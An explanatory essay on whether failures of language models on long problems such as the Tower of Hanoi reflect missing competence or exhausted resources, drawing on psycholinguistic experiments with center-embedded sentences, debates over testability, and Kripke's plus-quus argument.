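# Competence and Resource Limits in Judging Whether AI Systems Can Reason

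## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Competence is the knowledge or procedure a person or machine has for a whole family of problems, considered apart from the limits on using it. Performance is what that person or machine does on particular problems under particular conditions. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between what speakers know of their language and what they manage to say and understand. Researchers now apply this distinction to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model may solve short versions of a problem and fail long ones. Such a model may have no general method, or it may have one but run out of room to finish or make a mistake along the way.

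People are in the same position with arithmetic. Suppose a woman can work out 47 × 86 in her head, but loses track and gives a wrong answer when she tries to multiply two ten-digit numbers. With pencil and paper she gets the right answer, slowly. She must already have known how to multiply, since she learned nothing about multiplication from using paper. Her mental attempt failed because the school method for two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred single-digit products, which she has to combine into ten rows and then add up, and hardly anyone can hold ten rows of digits in mind. It took the second attempt to establish this, because her first failure would have looked the same if she had only learned some tricks for two-digit numbers.

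Psychologists have measured how much mental arithmetic depends on memory. Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, counted at least two steps in multiplying a two-digit number by a one-digit number and at least five in multiplying two two-digit numbers. Among 47 adults, the more accurate multipliers were also better at keeping several running totals in mind while small sums changed them (a correlation of 0.615). That memory task involved sums, so it might have measured skill with numbers. In a second experiment, however, a spatial updating task without numbers also predicted performance on the harder problems. *Convergent Evaluation of Working Memory and Arithmetic Ability in a Child*, a 2017 study of one boy with autism, is closer to the pencil-and-paper case. He did poorly at spoken multiplication and division but could do the same calculations in writing.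 One child is thin evidence about children, but the comparison is the right one because the problems stay the same and only the memory aid changes.

Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, sharpened the contrast by imagining two devices. Device F stores the rules of arithmetic but has working space for only some computations, while an engineer built device F* to do exactly those computations. The two behave identically on every problem. With more memory, F can handle more problems without further instruction, but the engineer has to redesign F*. The woman with the pencil corresponds to F. The question here is whether a given language model is more like F or F*. This is complicated by the fact that nobody designed the model to be either, and it may have a method that works for part of the family of problems and fails on the rest.

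### How a language model works through a problem

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. To produce an answer, it runs all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations that gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculations on the longer text. This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer or reaches a limit.

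Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern the calculation. The weights then stay the same while the text, or context, grows. So if a model has a general method for some family of problems, the method is in the weights, unless the prompt spells it out. The intermediate results of a long calculation mostly have to be stored in the context.

Written working matters because a model applies the same number of successive layers of calculation to each token, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that has to answer a long multiplication at once must therefore do all the calculation in very few passes through those layers. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. Each partial result in it becomes input for later tokens, much like the woman's ten rows on paper. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought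 first. According to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, its reasoning models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens this way, depending on the problem, and developers can turn the effort up or down.

A model works within two limits, and its chain of thought counts toward both. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including those it is writing. The output limit is the largest number it can write in one answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from in training. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of one million tokens and an output limit of 128,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and the same output limit for that model.

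When a model reaches a limit, it stops mid-work. OpenAI warns developers that this can happen before any visible answer appears, in which case the response comes back with the status "incomplete". A researcher who scores only visible answers would record that blank as a wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy and recall also get worse as the number of tokens grows. This can start long before the context window is full, and no error message reports it. A model with a million-token window therefore does not reliably remember everything that fits in it.

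Developers can work around the limits by giving the model tools, such as a place to run programs, or by having software summarize the earlier part of a long session so that the work can continue past the context window. These choices are part of the test setup, which is everything around the model in an evaluation: the prompt, the tools, any stored notes, the token budget and the scoring. A model with the same weights can perform quite differently in two setups.

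### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle comes up repeatedly in this debate. It has three pegs and disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never putting a disk on a smaller one.

The minimum number of moves follows from a short argument. At some point the largest disk has to move, and it can do so only when all the others sit on the one peg it is neither leaving nor going to. So the player must move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk once, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Writing M(n) for the minimum with n disks:

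M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255, 10 disks take 1,023 and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi doesn't get harder as disks are added. A player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. A child can learn this in a few minutes, but the length of the solution roughly doubles with every disk. Because of this, the puzzle looked like a good way to study reasoning models, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers that used it, started an argument about what the models' failures meant.

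Suppose that writing one move takes eight tokens, which is a guess, since the number depends on the notation. The full list of moves for 13 disks then takes 65,528 tokens, which fits within an output limit of 128,000. The list for 14 disks takes 131,064 and doesn't fit. Doubling the limit would make room for only one more disk. Even at one token per move, the list for 20 disks would be about eight times the limit, no matter how good the model is at the puzzle.

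### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose a researcher asks a model for every move that solves the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and doesn't get a correct list. The model may lack a general procedure, having learned only published solutions for small towers or some habit that happens to work on them but doesn't extend to ten disks. Or the model may know the procedure but run out of a resource, so that the list breaks off or the model loses track of earlier moves.

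The model may instead have made an execution error, a slip in carrying out a procedure it has. Even when slips are rare, the chance of making at least one grows with the number of moves. If each move is correct with probability 0.999 (the per-step accuracy) and slips are independent, the chance of a flawless list is 0.999^255, or 77%, for eight disks and 36% for ten.

Finally, the model may have stopped partway through the solution without attempting the rest. For example, it might write out thirty moves, write that the pattern continues, and stop with most of its token budget unused.

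These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when the researcher changes the test.

| Explanation | If the problem gets shorter | If the resource gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Missing procedure | Success only at sizes that the model's shortcut covers | Failure stays at about the same size |
| Exhausted resource | Success once the work fits | Failure moves to a larger size, often one that can be calculated in advance |
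| Execution error | The success rate climbs gradually | Little change, unless the model uses the room to check its work |
| Declining | The model writes the solution out in full | Little change; a firmer instruction does more |

Shortening the problem is the weaker test, because all four explanations allow for success on small enough cases. It helps to see whether performance changes suddenly or gradually with problem size, but that takes many sizes and many attempts at each. Enlarging the resource is closer to handing over the pencil and paper. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They described a line of up to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of two of them. The model answered 77.1% of the questions correctly with no chain of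 thought and 99.9% of the same questions correctly at high reasoning effort, so the lack of written working accounts for nearly all of the first set of failures.

The result at the next size up, 2,048 people, is harder to interpret. At high effort, the model got 94.0% right in one wording and only 65.0% in an equivalent one. None of its answers hit the token limit, so cut-off answers can't explain the gap, but slips, degraded recall or a method that depends on wording could. The researchers also changed how they presented the problems at that size, so length may not be the cause. Jiang and Zhai themselves hold that a finite set of tests can expose failures but can't identify their internal cause. This seems right for a single test of right and wrong answers, but several tests that each change one thing can considerably narrow down the possible causes.

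A system's success with more resources doesn't show whether it had the right procedure from the start. A clever person who had never learned long multiplication might work it out, given paper and a free afternoon. A model with a large token budget might likewise find a procedure as it works, and its success would look just like that of a system that already had the procedure. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what was in the weights, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the model will do with a large budget.

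The causes can also overlap. A model may decline to list a million moves because it correctly estimated in its chain of thought that they won't fit, so the refusal results from the output limit. The four explanations also don't cover every cause. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 work, lists prompt format and tokenization, the way software cuts text into tokens, among the other things that affect performance. A model that can't produce the answer format a test requires may still have the ability the test is meant to measure.

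*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers the sensible general rule that a failure need not count against an ability if something else explains the failure better than the ability's absence does. People can invent an excuse for any failure, so to count as better, a rival explanation ought to predict something, such as where the failures will start or what will make them go away.

### Why the answer matters

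People mostly want to know whether a model can reason so that they can predict what it will do next, perhaps with more memory, better tools or more time. Two forecasters could see the same model fail at 14 disks and make different predictions. One who thinks the model lacks the procedure expects the failures to continue until somebody trains a better model, while one who blames the output limit expects the same model to succeed, with its weights unchanged, as soon as a developer lets it write its moves to a file in installments.

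A company that blames a model's failure on a tight token budget, when the model lacks a procedure for the task, will pay for more tokens that don't help. A safety tester who makes the opposite mistake will report that a model can't do something that a user with more money or a better test setup then gets it to do.

If a system fails because of execution errors, the forecast depends on its accuracy per step. The system's horizon length is the number of steps after which its chance of having made no error falls to one half. This is about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and about 6,931 at 99.99%, so an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point makes the horizon ten times longer. If the system fails because it declines to do the work, a new line in the prompt could quickly change that.

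## What experiments with nested sentences showed about people

The distinction between competence and performance took its standard form in Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Chomsky wanted linguists to study an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly, makes no slips, and has no "memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest", though he knew that no such person exists. This speaker is in effect Miller and Chomsky's device F, which stores the rules, with all the working space it needs.

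This lets a linguist ask separately whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it is acceptable. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language generate it, and acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once. Chomsky assigned grammaticality to the study of competence and acceptability to the study of performance, and he treated both as matters of degree. An experimenter can measure acceptability, for instance by how quickly and accurately people recall a sentence. A grammatical sentence can be unacceptable because it overloads memory or because it is clumsy.

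The standard example is center-embedding, which means placing a clause inside another clause. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the words "that the dog chased" interrupt the main clause. Three rules are enough to generate this sentence and endless others like it:

Sentence → noun phrase + verb

Noun phrase → "the" + noun

Noun phrase → "the" + noun + "that" + noun phrase + verb

The last rule puts a noun phrase inside a noun phrase, so a speaker can apply it again to the inner phrase, and so on. A finite set of rules therefore generates sentences of any depth. Chomsky and Miller argued in 1963 that people fail on the deep ones because their memory is limited, and that the rules themselves have no cutoff. Much of this argument's appeal is that it needs fewer rules. A linguist who wanted the sentences to stop at some depth would have to add a rule for that purpose alone, which is unnecessary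 if memory already accounts for the failures.

The same failures had two other possible explanations. The linguist Peter Reich held that the language itself allows one embedding but not two. Alternatively, people may be good at the kinds of sentence they have often met, so that experience matters more than rules or memory size. If Chomsky and Miller were right, paper and time should help people with deeply nested sentences. If Reich was right, they shouldn't help much, because people would have no rule to apply more carefully. If experience matters most, people who grow up with different languages should fail at different points.

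### One sentence at four depths

The table shows the same sentence with zero to three embeddings. The last column gives the number of subjects that still lack a verb after each noun and verb.

| Depth | Sentence | Subjects waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cat meowed. | 1, 0 |
| 1 | The cat that the dog chased meowed. | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | The cat that the dog that the boy owned chased meowed. | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
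| 3 | The cat that the dog that the boy that the teacher praised owned chased meowed. | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

At depth 3, a listener has to remember four subjects before hearing any verb. The verbs then come in reverse order, so "praised" goes with the teacher, mentioned last, and "meowed" goes with the cat, mentioned first.

The same fifteen words can state the same facts in another order: "The teacher praised the boy that owned the dog that chased the cat that meowed." In this right-branching sentence, each new clause comes at the end of the one before it. Readers never have to remember more than one subject while waiting for its verb, and most people follow the sentence easily. So neither the number of words nor the facts explain why the center-embedded version is hard.

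A listener with finite memory must misjudge some nested sentences, whatever rules they know. Suppose their memory can be in only K distinguishable states. Among K + 1 sentences that open with different numbers of subjects, at least two must leave the memory in the same state, say those with six and seven subjects. The listener must then judge the same continuation of both in the same way, and so will either accept a sentence with the wrong number of verbs or reject one with the right number. The mere fact that people fail on deep sentences is therefore no evidence for or against their having the general rule. The useful evidence is where and how they fail, and what changes the point at which they fail.

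The number of waiting subjects doesn't explain all of the difficulty. In 1982, Anne De Roeck and colleagues published a counterexample, a sentence whose subject is "example-sentences that people that you know produce", followed immediately by the main verb. It has two embeddings, like the sentence about the boy's dog, but is much easier to read, perhaps partly because "you" doesn't introduce a new person to keep track of. A flat ban on double embedding would have to exclude this sentence, which is a problem for Reich.

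### Recall, and lists that have no grammar

Miller and Isard (1964) compared how well people recalled self-embedded sentences and their right-branching equivalents. Larkin and Burns (1977) report in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* that recall in that experiment dropped sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. Other researchers found a similar pattern of difficulty when they asked people to paraphrase sentences or judge their acceptability, or timed their reading.

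The drop fits a memory limit, but it fits the other two accounts about as well. If the rules of English allowed only one embedding, part of a sentence with two would be an unstructured list of words, which people recall poorly. Inexperience could also produce the drop, since sentences with two embeddings are very rare in ordinary conversation.

Larkin and Burns therefore removed the grammar from the task. They had 79 students at the University of Maryland listen to lists of four, six, eight or ten items, at about one item per second, and pair the first item with the last, the second with the next to last, and so on, as a listener must do with the subjects and verbs of a center-embedded sentence. Some students heard only digits, others letters followed by digits, and others nouns followed by verbs. Another group heard embedded sentences built from those nouns and verbs and had to restate each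 one as a set of simple sentences. The table gives the average number of correct pairs in three of these conditions. Guessing yields about one correct pair at any length.

| Embeddings | Pairs to find | Digits | Nouns and verbs | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.26 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

The last two columns matter most. The students did almost as badly on bare lists of nouns and verbs as on full sentences, and the differences were not statistically significant at any length. The lists have no grammar, so missing grammatical knowledge cannot explain the failures on them. Pairing the nouns with the verbs was hard enough to cause failure by itself, so we do not need a cutoff in the rules of English to explain why these students failed on the sentences.

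Larkin and Burns went further and concluded that memory has no special breaking point between one embedding and two. The digit results support this, since the share of pairs that students got right declined steadily. The sentence results are less clear, because students were already close to guessing at two embeddings. Larkin and Burns relied on finding no significant difference between conditions in the rate of decline, but with only 15 to 17 students in each of the main conditions, they could have missed a real difference.

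With short lists, the students almost always remembered the items, and their mistakes came from pairing them wrongly, so they had lost the order. They also misread nearly 15% of the sentences with a single embedding, a kind that English speakers use every day. Larkin and Burns suggest that context, expectations and the rhythm of speech may be indispensable in ordinary conversation. If so, laboratory tests, which remove all of these, underestimate what people can do.

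The argument from lists to sentences has a gap, though, because students who do no better on sentences than on lists may be treating the sentences as lists. In that case the experiment measures their memory for pairs and shows little about whether they have a rule for embedding. Larkin and Burns acknowledged that they couldn't be sure the students had used their normal way of understanding sentences. The one sign that some had was that students did better on doubly embedded sentences when the meaning hinted at which noun went with which verb, while the same hints made no difference in the lists.

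### What practice, time and paper changed

The woman who couldn't multiply ten-digit numbers in her head succeeded with pencil and paper, without any further teaching. The equivalent test for deeply nested sentences is to help people's memory without teaching them the rule, and separately to teach them the rule without helping their memory.

According to Larkin and Burns, Stolz (1967) found that teaching people the syntax of embedded sentences did not radically improve their comprehension. This counts against the idea that people fail mainly because they haven't been taught the construction. Blaubergs and Braine (1974) also began by teaching the structure, then tested comprehension by asking questions about each sentence. Their participants understood embedded sentences as well as right-branching ones until the sentences contained three or more subject–object phrases. This is roughly what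 we would expect if memory were the limit, since people can know the rule and still be unable to remember enough of the sentence to apply it. But as Larkin and Burns objected, embedded sentences make other demands besides memory, so comparing the two types of sentence can't isolate the effect of memory.

Students in the Larkin and Burns experiment who practiced without teaching showed no discernible improvement over 60 trials. Larkin and Burns had discarded the first 12 trials of each session, so the result would not reflect a quick early gain. An hour of practice is also very little compared with a lifetime of using a language.

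Written help had the largest effect. In *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids* (1969), Craun and Freedle gave one group of people specially structured embedded sentences as aids before showing them more complex ones. Many in this group then correctly matched every subject with its verb and object, while people who had not received the aids scored close to the minimum possible. Larkin and Burns summarized the work more cautiously, writing that performance "may improve somewhat" when people have rehearsal time and written aids to memory.

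Perfect scores are hard to explain if people's grammar stops at one embedding, unless they can learn a new piece of grammar within one session. An unbounded rule fits the scores better. But Craun and Freedle's aids were themselves embedded sentences, so they may have shown people how the construction works. In the multiplication example, this would be like giving someone a worked sum along with the pencil. People who score near the minimum without a worked example and perfectly with one may already have had the rule but lacked a way to apply it, or they may have worked it out during the session.

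Chomsky allowed for the second possibility. *Aspects* described an ideal speaker, which doesn't imply that every actual speaker of English has the same rules and differs only in memory. *Real Language Users* quotes a 1980 passage in which Chomsky found it "entirely conceivable" that many people never develop some complex structures, perhaps because their surroundings don't provide enough stimulation. It also criticizes many of his followers for ignoring this and treating real speakers as ideal speakers with performance limits. If some people never develop these structures, the experiments could have mixed people who had the rule but ran out of memory with people who never acquired it, and averaging their results would hide the difference.

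### The verb that nobody misses

People also make the opposite mistake and accept a sentence that the grammar excludes. Many readers find nothing wrong with "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated." It has three subjects but only two verbs, because the verb for "the maid" is missing. The complete sentence has "was cleaning every week" after "sent over".

Gibson and Thomas (1999) asked people to rate nested sentences in a questionnaire, and people rated the ones with a missing verb no worse than the complete ones. Christiansen and MacDonald later had people judge sentences word by word and then rate each sentence as a whole. These participants preferred the ungrammatical versions, even though the experimenters had controlled for length. French speakers also prefer the ungrammatical versions.

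Gibson and Thomas explained the effect with a small calculation. At the word "service", a reader expects several more things, and each expectation takes more memory to hold the more new people or things have appeared since it arose. They assumed that holding the expectation of the apartment's main verb takes no memory. The maid's clause needs a verb and a link to its object, and each takes 2 units because the maid and the service have both appeared since those expectations arose. The service's clause needs the same two things at 1 unit each. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 units. If that exceeds what memory can hold, the reader drops the expectation that takes the most memory, which is the maid's clause at 4 units. The reader then attaches "was well decorated" to the apartment, and the sentence feels finished.

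Gibson's later theory, from 2000, instead adds up the effort of connecting every verb to its nouns. A sentence with one fewer verb takes less total effort, but the theory doesn't explain why readers fail to notice that the middle verb, in particular, is missing. In either version, this is the kind of mistake we would expect if memory is finite, because a reader who can't tell three pending subjects from two will accept two verbs where the grammar requires three.

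Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, measured reading as it happened, whereas ratings only record what people think after they have finished. In seven experiments, participants read sentences such as "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", either complete or without "hurt". In most experiments, they pressed a key to reveal each word, which hid the previous one. In the other two, a camera tracked their eyes as they read the whole sentence. A reader who has forgotten that the craftsman needs a verb should stumble over the complete sentence, because it seems to have one verb too many.

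In the first experiment, 49 English readers at the University of Michigan took roughly a third longer to read the word after the last verb when the sentence was complete and grammatical than when it was incomplete. A repetition with extra words between the verbs showed the same pattern, as did an eye-tracking experiment with 47 people.

The opposite happened in German, where 39 students at the University of Potsdam took about 14% longer to read the last verb when the middle verb was missing, so they had noticed something was wrong. Another 51 students, whose eye movements were tracked, also re-read the last verb more in the ungrammatical version. Both languages permit these sentences, and both sets of sentences had three subjects waiting for verbs, but only the German readers kept expecting all three verbs.

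Vasishth and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. German puts the verb at the end of subordinate clauses, so its readers are used to waiting for it, while English readers usually get the verb soon after its subject. German also requires commas around relative clauses, which might have helped readers keep track of how many verbs were still to come. To check this, the researchers added commas to the English sentences and tested 50 more people in Michigan and 41 in Dundee, who still found the ungrammatical sentences easier. This rules out commas as a cue that works for every reader, but German readers have years of practice using them, and the researchers leave open that this contributes to the difference.

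These results are the strongest evidence in this literature for the role of experience. They are a serious problem for any theory in which a fixed memory limit, the same for speakers of every language, sets the depth at which people fail. An unbounded grammar remains possible, because memory could still be the bottleneck if training determines how much of a particular kind of material it can hold. The position of German verbs explains the difference between the languages, whereas saying that German has a deeper grammatical bound only describes it. Engelmann and Vasishth reproduced both the English and the German patterns with a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that learns from examples. So exposure to the two languages may be enough to produce the difference, without a separate grammar and a separate memory limit.

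The eye-tracking experiments are also evidence about how much time and paper help. The whole sentence stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key, so people could re-read it as often as they liked. But English readers answered only about 55% of the yes-or-no questions about the complete sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They were paying attention, since their accuracy over all the sentences in the experiment, including simpler ones, was 79%. In the German eye-tracking experiment, readers answered 69% of the questions about complete sentences correctly.

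Vasishth and colleagues draw no theoretical conclusion from these scores, because they wrote the questions only to keep people reading for meaning, and students have little reason to work hard on a sentence about a carpenter. Even so, the English score is a reason not to assume that text on a page automatically reduces the load on memory. The page holds the words, but the reader still has to work out which noun goes with which verb and remember the answer. Pencil and paper help with multiplication because the person writes down the intermediate results, but these readers had nothing to write with.

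### How deep real sentences go

Experimenters invent their sentences, so the linguist Fred Karlsson looked for ones from actual use. His *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (2007) analyzed 119 multiple center-embeddings from seven European languages, including English, Finnish, German and Latin. Only thirteen had three embeddings, and none had more. He found that even double center-embedding is practically absent from speech.

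Karlsson also found that most of the embedded clauses were relative clauses specifying the subject of the clause around them. Karlsson found no examples of the construction in which each noun is the object of the clause that follows it, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". The sentences about the boy's dog, the maid and the carpenter all use this construction. De Roeck and colleagues gave a readable example, but they made it up to prove a point. Much of the experimental evidence therefore concerns a construction that people almost never encounter, which makes it hard to tell whether they struggle with it because of limited memory or lack of experience.

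Karlsson concluded that unlimited embedding is not a central design feature of language in use. His evidence supports this claim about use, but the absence of deep embeddings from actual texts doesn't contradict Chomsky and Miller, because they never expected people to use them. A strict limit of one embedding fits the evidence less well, because careful writers sometimes exceed it.

The difference in nesting depth between speech and writing is more informative than the maximum depth. Karlsson traces multiple center-embedding to the arrival of written language, and to the long, suspended sentences of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. If memory limits how deeply people nest sentences, they should nest more deeply when they start to write, because writers have time to plan and revise and readers can look back. They did, though only by a level or two. But those writers also belonged to a tradition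 that admired and taught such sentences, so education and fashion could account for some of the increase.

Right-branching sentences are a useful comparison because they put little strain on memory. In *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010), Karlsson reports that grammar sets no limit on how many clauses can be added at the end of a sentence. Yet in English, Finnish, German and Swedish, people avoid going more than three levels below the main clause in simple styles, or more than five in complex ones. Each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth. At that rate, clauses at the fourth level are some 340 times rarer than clauses at the first. If even sentences this easy to follow become rare so quickly with depth, the lack of recorded examples with four center-embeddings may partly reflect how seldom people have a reason to use so many levels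 of clauses, and it can't establish a limit in either grammar or memory.

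## Whether a claim about competence can be tested at all

None of the experiments with nested sentences forced anyone to give up the unbounded rule. When people failed at two embeddings, the rule's defenders could attribute the failure to limited memory. When German readers did better than English ones, the defenders could add that practice changes how much memory can hold. Both explanations are reasonable, but a critic may ask whether any result would have counted against the rule, since the experiments tested it only if some result would have.

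Chomsky (1965) offered a grammar as a description of an ideal speaker's "intrinsic competence", so by itself it predicts nothing about what real people do. To predict behavior, a researcher has to add a theory of how people use the grammar, including their memory, their attention and the order in which they process a sentence. If the predicted behavior doesn't occur, at least one of the two, the grammar or the theory of its use, is false, but logic alone can't determine which.

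Chomsky relied on this in 1981, in a passage that Christiansen quotes in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (1994). He called it a fallacy to conclude from a failed prediction that T must change, because linguists have independent evidence for T and "no reason at all to believe that P is true". His logic is right, and other sciences work the same way. An astronomer who finds a planet in the wrong place may suspect her telescope before the law of gravity. But she can test the telescope by pointing it at a lamp on a distant hill. If a linguist can add to P whatever limit the latest result requires, and never has to test P on anything else, then no evidence about behavior can count against T.

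Christiansen, who was building neural-network models of language at the University of Edinburgh, thought that linguists had reached this position. He described the distinction between competence and performance as a "protective belt" around their theories. He also thought they chose their data in a circular way. The data are mainly people's judgments about whether sentences are grammatical. Marks found in 1968 that people judge sentences with more than one center-embedding to be ungrammatical. Linguists attribute those judgments to performance, but they treat other judgments, collected in exactly the same way, as facts about competence. The judgments can hardly test the theory if linguists use the theory to decide which ones count.

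The history partly supports this complaint. In 1957, Chomsky proposed that people would read an ungrammatical sentence aloud with the intonation of a list of unrelated words. Miller reported in 1962 that people recite center-embedded sentences that way, and linguists soon dropped the test and kept the rule. Miller and Chomsky had also suggested that a sentence takes longer to process the more grammatical transformations its derivation needs. Experiments in the 1960s found no such relation, and researchers replaced the proposal with looser links between grammar and processing. Giving up a refuted link is normal in science, but each time this happened, researchers had one fewer way to test T against behavior.

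A linguist may answer that scientists always use theories to sort their data. Dupre (2021) argues in *Realism and Observation* that this way of sorting makes sense only if linguistic theories describe something real in speakers' minds. That seems right, but it means that anyone who discards a judgment because memory got in the way has made a claim about memory, which psychologists can check.

Psychologists who study reasoning faced the same problem. Philip Johnson-Laird wrote in 1983 that he couldn't see what would count as crucial evidence that someone had violated logic, because "it is always possible to provide an alternative explanation for an error".

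### Accounts that need no unbounded rule

If behavior can't count against an unbounded rule, a theory without one may be preferable. Reich proposed in 1969 that the grammar is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, defends this proposal for its simplicity. Speakers can lengthen a sentence indefinitely by listing more names or adding more clauses at the end, and a finite automaton can generate all of those sentences. Only nesting of unlimited depth requires a more powerful device. Kornai cites experiments in which English speakers reacted the same way to very deeply nested sentences whether they had the right number of verbs or one too many or too few. A grammar that distinguishes the correct sentences from the incorrect ones doesn't help explain those reactions.

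Kornai estimated the size of the automaton. He assumed that speakers can complete any grammatical beginning of a sentence within four words, and that at most 10^4 states lead to any given state in one step. Working back from the end of the sentence gives at most (10^4)^4 = 10^16 states. But a beginning with five subjects that still lack verbs needs at least five more words, so the four-word assumption rules out sentences of that depth. The calculation estimates how large a finite grammar might be, but gives no reason to think that the grammar is finite.

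His argument from the brain has a similar weakness. The brain has finitely many neurons, each with finitely many states, so it amounts to a finite automaton. The same is true of every computer and of the woman who knows long multiplication. Her behavior must have a bound, but the bound could come from her method or from the space she has to carry it out.

Watching people under fixed conditions won't settle the matter either, because a follower of Reich can propose a finite automaton that handles whatever depth they reach. *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules* recounts that Chomsky himself published a method in 1959 for building finite automata that handle an unbounded grammar's sentences up to any chosen depth.

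The accounts predict different results when the limit is relaxed, so linguists usually answer Reich by pointing out that practice, extra time and paper improve people's performance on nested sentences but not on strings that break the rules. Christiansen pointed out that in Miller and Isard's recall experiment, practice also helped people with random strings of words. Over five trials, their recall of these strings roughly doubled, a gain three times as large as for the nested sentences. If improvement with practice revealed hidden knowledge of a rule, people would need hidden knowledge of random strings too. He suspected that in both cases people stop processing language in the ordinary way and work on the words deliberately, like a puzzle.

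Improvement on its own is poor evidence of competence, because anybody can learn a string by heart. Random strings presumably leave more room for improvement, since people start out worse on them. Improvement on sentences may still differ in kind from improvement on random strings. A better experiment would use new sentences on every trial and have participants say who did what to whom, since rote learning can't help with a sentence they have never seen.

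Reich put a cutoff into the grammar. Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, tried to do without one. They trained simple recurrent networks on small artificial languages. Such a network reads one word at a time, carries an internal state forward from each word to the next, and learns by trying to predict the next word. Nobody gives it any grammatical rules or a separate store for unfinished clauses. Like people, the networks did worse on center-embedding than on right-branching sentences. They also did worse on it than on cross-dependency, a construction found in Dutch. With numbers marking which noun (N) belongs to which verb (V), the two orders are:

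Center-embedding: N1 N2 N3 V3 V2 V1

Cross-dependency: N1 N2 N3 V1 V2 V3

*The language faculty that wasn't* (2015), a later review by Christiansen and Chater, describes a follow-up in which Christiansen and MacDonald trained networks on two languages that differed only in which of these constructions they contained. They then measured how well the networks' word-by-word predictions agreed with the grammar on ten new sentences. The two constructions were equally hard with one embedding, but center-embedding was harder with two. Bach and colleagues had found the same pattern when German and Dutch speakers rated sentences in their own languages. This is a problem for models of human memory as a stack, a store that returns the latest item first, because center-embedding requires that order and so should be the easier of the two.

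The networks also yielded a correct prediction about human readers. On sentences with two embeddings, the networks' output fit the ungrammatical version with a missing verb better than the complete one. Christiansen and MacDonald ran their word-by-word test to check whether human readers also favored the ungrammatical version, and the readers did.

This account relies largely on experience, and some evidence from bilingual readers supports it. Dutch and German speakers notice a missing verb in their own language but overlook it when they read English. Their memory is the same in both languages, although reading a foreign language is itself a burden. But experience doesn't explain everything. De Vries and colleagues taught German and Dutch speakers nested sequences of nonsense syllables, such as "ba wu yo no tu la", in which "ba" goes with "la", "wu" with "tu" and "yo" with "no". Both groups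 overlooked a wrong syllable where the middle verb would be in a real sentence. That looks like a general limit on handling sequences, which years of using German or Dutch can partly overcome for real sentences.

*Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach* (2019) objects that Christiansen and Chater rule out a recursive description in advance and then never explain what "limited recursive structure" is. It adds that competence may be real even though nobody can observe it. The same is true of many things in science, but this removes an objection to competence without providing evidence for it.

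The two sides may also disagree less than they think. According to *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code* (2010), a grammar and a theory of processing can describe the same object at different levels. An engineer can likewise describe a pocket calculator by its circuits or by the arithmetic it does. A network could then have a grammar in the sense that a calculator does arithmetic. The arithmetic description is useful because we can use it to predict what a calculator with a longer display would show. It is much less clear how anyone could know what a larger version of a person or a trained network would do.

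### Plus and quus

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke published an argument that this is a problem even for addition. Take someone who has added many pairs of numbers, all of them below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they fit equally well a function that Kripke called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

When somebody asks her for 68 + 57, she should answer 125 if she has been adding and 5 if she has been "quadding". She will presumably answer 125, but she has still answered only finitely many questions, and her answers also fit other functions like quus that differ from addition at some larger number she hasn't been asked about.

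Kripke's own question was about meaning. He asked what fact about the woman makes it true that she has meant plus all along. A natural answer is that she is disposed to give the sum whenever someone asks for it. But some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so she isn't disposed to give every sum. Defenders therefore say she would give those sums if she had a larger brain and lived longer. Kripke asked how anyone could know that, and thought such speculation was best left to "science fiction writers and futurologists".

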